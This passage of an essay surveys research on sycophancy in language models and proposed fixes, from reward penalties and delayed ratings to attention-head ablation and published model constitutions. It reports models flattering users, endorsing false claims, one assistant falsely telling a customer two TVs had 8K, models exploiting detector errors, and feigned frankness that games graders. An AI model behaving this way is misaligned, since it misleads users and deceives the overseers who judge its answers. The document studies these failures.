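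When scores vary within each group, the average gap is no longer the right penalty. In the earlier case, where one correction in ten was superb, the average gap was 0.7. At an optimization strength of 0.5, the penalty needed is only about 0.4, because training already makes the superb corrections more common. At a strength of 2, no penalty is needed.

This penalty only prevents an increase in agreement with false beliefs. A model that agreed with 30 percent of them before reinforcement learning would still do so afterwards, and a developer who wanted less would need a larger penalty. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation and might not work for new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single value for every prompt. They did not test their penalty on a model.

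In a similar earlier experiment, Papadatos and Freedman (2024, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*) trained a small classifier to recognize sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity as it read them. They subtracted a multiple of the classifier's score from the reward, small enough that the original reward still counted for more. They then had another model comment on 300 poems. For each poem, the user gave no opinion, said he really liked it, or said he really disliked it. The model wrote up to 32 comments each time, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward.

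Choosing from more comments made the chosen ones follow the user's opinion more closely with the original reward, and less closely with the corrected one. Only the user's opinion changed, as in Plutarch's test, so this is a result about flattery. But Papadatos and Freedman selected among a model's answers without retraining it. They also measured whether a comment changed with the user's opinion, not whether it was a fair judgment of the poem.

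The penalty makes the model depend on the detector that measures agreement. An answer can take a user's side by emphasis alone, and a detector may fail to distinguish a neutral answer from a mildly supportive one. If the detector makes systematic errors, training will find answers that exploit them, and the model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Papadatos and Freedman also cite research that found such classifiers unreliable on unfamiliar material.

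A reward model may not distinguish deserved agreement from flattery. *yes boss the ai that always agrees with you is not helping*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes tests by Fein and colleagues in 2026. Most of the models sided with a user's wrong suggestion more than 24 percent of the time, and two did so 58 and 60 percent of the time.

### Ratings after the consequences

A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of the chat has to guess how much he'll like what he buys, and the assistant has just influenced that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on such ratings therefore encourages advice that raises false hopes. They propose showing the rater what happened after the advice before asking for a rating. Letting real people make bad purchases would be slow and hard to justify, so a language model simulates the consequences.

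Liang and colleagues tested the idea in three settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and advice about courses. In the shop, the assistant could see the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them before buying one or none. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when an $800 model would have done scored 0.8.

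The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. A large language model simulated both the customers and the raters. In one version it rated the conversation immediately, and in another it did so after receiving some information about how the purchase had turned out.

With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. With delayed ratings, satisfaction and value rose together. In one example, a customer wanted 8K resolution, but none of the three televisions available had it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings said that two did, while the one trained on delayed ratings said that none did. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with real people, who made better choices with the assistant trained on delayed ratings and were more satisfied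 with it.

Training in the shop alone also changed how the assistants did on standard tests of truthfulness, including one that covers sycophancy. The assistant with delayed ratings did better, while the one with immediate ratings did worse than it had before the training.

An AI judge did not prevent the problem by itself, since a language model gave the ratings in both versions. It had played the customer, with only the customer's information, and had been misled as a customer would be. When only the timing changed, the assistant became more honest. This supports the view that a judge's position can matter more than what kind of judge it is.

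The delayed version depends on the simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicted that desert towns buy many umbrellas, training would reward a chatbot for encouraging the shop. But the chatbot could not worsen this error by charming anybody, because the simulator's input does not include the conversation. Liang and colleagues argue that even a model's own predictions can therefore serve as the simulator.

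Later knowledge also keeps Prendergast's worker honest, but delayed ratings work less well when no later event would settle the question. A customer can find out whether a television has 8K resolution after buying it, but a patron may never discover anything that changes his opinion of his own verses. These experiments also concern misleading advice more than praise. A vain customer might know that his purchase had failed and still give a high rating because he enjoyed the compliments.

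### Keeping the user's opinion from the model

A user can keep his opinion to himself, as the boss in Prendergast's model should. He can ask "Does muscle turn into fat?" instead of typing "I'm sure muscle turns into fat".

In *Ask don't tell* (2026), researchers had a model turn users' statements into questions before answering them. This reduced sycophancy significantly, and by more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. They tried this after experiments, described by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which statements of any kind produced substantially more sycophancy than questions. Models also became more sycophantic as the user sounded more certain, from a plain statement to a conviction, and stating the view in the first person increased the effect.

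This remedy takes little effort, and a user can apply it without the developer's help. It also removes information that the model may need. A chatbot that is told a user believes muscle turns into fat can explain where the idea comes from, but if it receives only the question, it may answer correctly without clearing up his confusion. When the model rewrites the message, it also has to identify which parts are opinions. In "I take blood thinners and think aspirin is safe," a developer might want to hide the opinion about aspirin but would certainly want to keep the fact about blood thinners.

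Removing the user's opinion from one message may not be enough if the chatbot stores earlier ones. Researchers at Penn State and MIT studied 38 people who used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, and found that stored details about a user can make it more likely to agree with him or mirror his views. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a conversation in which someone reveals who he is increased inappropriate agreement, even when the conversation came from a different person. A long analytical text reduced it slightly, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. Personal conversation seems to make the model more agreeable, whether or not it includes the user's own views.

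A model can also make its own assumptions about what the user wants. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) describes simulated 20-turn conversations with an open-minded, suggestible user on subjects such as conspiracy theories and AI consciousness. The researchers had each model state its assumptions about the user as it replied. All the models increasingly assumed that he wanted emotional support and company, and that he knew things they didn't. The second assumption would give them a reason to defer to him. Nobody had told them either thing, and rewriting his first message as a question would not have stopped them from inferring it later.

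Developers can instead leave the opinion in the message and stop the model from using it. Wei and colleagues trained models on examples in which the correct answer had nothing to do with the user's stated opinion. According to Papadatos and Freedman, this reduced agreement with the user by an average of 20 percent on survey questions about language research, the subject of the training examples, but brought no improvement on questions about politics or philosophy.

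In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for where a user's opinion enters a model's reasoning. They found that a few attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another, pass along the user's stated opinion early in the process, however the user phrases it. Disabling these heads substantially reduced sycophancy and left the model's factual accuracy largely intact.

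But a user who asks only "Are you sure?" states no opinion for those heads to carry. Chen and colleagues found that a different set of heads suppressed the model's original correct answer after such challenges. A developer who disabled only the first set could therefore have a chatbot that ignores a user's theory but still abandons its own answer when the user questions it.

### Written rules about character

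OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how their models should behave, and both documents oppose flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its assistant to help users without flattering them or always agreeing with them. The facts in an answer should not change with how the user phrases a question. If the user states his view, the assistant may ask about it or sympathize, but it should not change its position merely to agree. When a user wants comments on his work, OpenAI prefers "a firm sounding board" to "a sponge that doles out praise".

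In a new constitution for Claude published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people or encourage them to rely on it more than is good for them. Some reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants a piece of code but does not want to learn programming. Anthropic also hopes that Claude's sense of security will not depend on approval or on never making mistakes, and that its helpfulness will come from something closer to generosity than servility.

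That part of the constitution resembles Aristotle's account of greatness of soul, in which a man speaks openly because he needs little from his listeners. OpenAI mainly describes what a frank assistant would do, while Anthropic also tries to describe a character that would have no reason to flatter. It is uncertain whether a language model can need approval, but a model trained to write like a secure person might still behave differently from one trained to write like a person anxious to please.

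Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI had already published its rule against sycophancy when it released the flattering update of GPT-4o in April 2025, and the rewards in training evidently influenced the model more than the rule did. Vennemeyer and colleagues' figures for excessive praise by Claude Sonnet 4.6 don't show whether the constitution works. To find out, Anthropic would have to train a second copy of the model without the passages on flattery and approval and compare the two. Neither company seems to have published such a comparison.

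Written rules can affect a model through training. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to write training examples and to rank possible answers. Using the document as a standard gives Anthropic, which wrote it, more influence over the model and gives users less. The model still depends on approval, because training rewards answers that look to Anthropic's judges like those of a character who doesn't need approval.

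### Asking for frankness

A user can tell a chatbot that he wants the truth, as Machiavelli advised princes to do with their advisers, and sometimes this helps. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested an instruction against sycophancy on questions that were based on online searches and included a user's mistaken belief. The instruction raised the share of correct answers from Qwen, Alibaba's model, by up to 7.2 percentage points, but it did not raise the accuracy of DeepSeek or Doubao, two other Chinese models.

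Letting the models reason before answering was not a reliable remedy either. It made all three less likely to move from a correct answer to an uncertain one, but more likely to adopt the user's mistake when they had started out uncertain. An uncertain model may treat the user's belief as the best evidence available, and reasoning would then give it more opportunity to find support for that belief.

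A more detailed instruction can do better. Naveed and Fain's frank version of GPT-5.4-mini differed from the default only in its instructions and kept far more of its correct answers under pressure. But people were less satisfied with it, so a company that depends on satisfied users has a reason to leave such an instruction out of its standard settings.

If the company leaves the choice to users, only users who ask for frankness get it. The people who most enjoy flattery are presumably the least likely to switch it off. A user can also withdraw the request as soon as he dislikes an answer, which is harder when a doctor or a program judges the answers.

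Warning users about flattery gives them some protection. In the simulation of false beliefs, users who knew the chatbot might flatter them discounted what it said and were misled less often. The Decoder reports that they remained vulnerable, especially to a chatbot that selected true statements in their favor. Even users who suspect a chatbot of doing this can't tell which facts it has left out.

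### Disagreement for show

A remedy can also go too far and make a model disagree with users who are right. Suppose a model starts out agreeing with 30 percent of users' false claims and 90 percent of their true ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the reward favors agreement by 0.5 in both cases and the optimization strength is 2. If the developer cannot tell true claims from false ones and penalizes all agreement equally, the results are:

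| Penalty on all agreement | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 90% |
| 1 | 14% | 77% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 55% |

A test that uses only false claims would rank the last model first, even though that model rejects nearly half of users' true claims. Tests for sycophancy therefore need to include both true and false claims.

Altering a model's internals can have a similar effect. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), researchers removed a tiny set of the weights that supported sycophancy in open models. Agreement fell significantly, and the models kept most of their other abilities, but they also responded less to corrections from reliable sources. Apparently the same weights help a model give in to a mistaken user and learn from an informed one. A chatbot altered this way might resist a user who pastes in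 a correct drug label as much as one who invents a dose.

The researchers also changed who the models believed would observe and judge their answers. The models kept using the information in the prompt even when they were no longer acting directly as the user's assistant. This suggests that some apparent deference is a general tendency to use whatever the prompt contains. If so, removing the listener's control over the reward would not remove all the apparent deference, and trying to suppress the rest could make the model stubborn.

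Stubbornness differs from the false frankness Plutarch described, in which a flatterer scolds his patron about some trifle. A chatbot could do the same by criticizing the lettering on the umbrella shop's sign without mentioning the lack of rain. The owner would feel he had received honest criticism, and a grader that only counted objections might also rate it as honest.

Training could produce this behavior whenever judges reward the appearance of frankness. A user who has chosen a blunt personality for his chatbot may enjoy seeing himself as someone who can take criticism, and he may give a thumbs-up to objections that are easy for him to accept. The chatbot would then flatter his self-image by disagreeing with him. Raters told to favor pushback could have the same effect if they had no time to check whether it was correct.

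Plutarch's test catches the simplest version, a chatbot that contradicts whatever the user says. If a chatbot opposes a plan when the user defends it, the user can start a new conversation and attack the same plan. A contrarian chatbot will now defend the plan, which shows that its verdict depends on the user's opinion as completely as a flatterer's does. A subtler flatterer passes the test because it makes the same minor criticism either way, such as faulting the sign on an umbrella shop in the desert. To detect it, a judge has to know the plan's most serious flaw and check whether the chatbot mentions it. That takes no expertise for the umbrella shop, but with a new drug or a legal strategy, the user may have asked the chatbot because he didn't know what was wrong with the plan.
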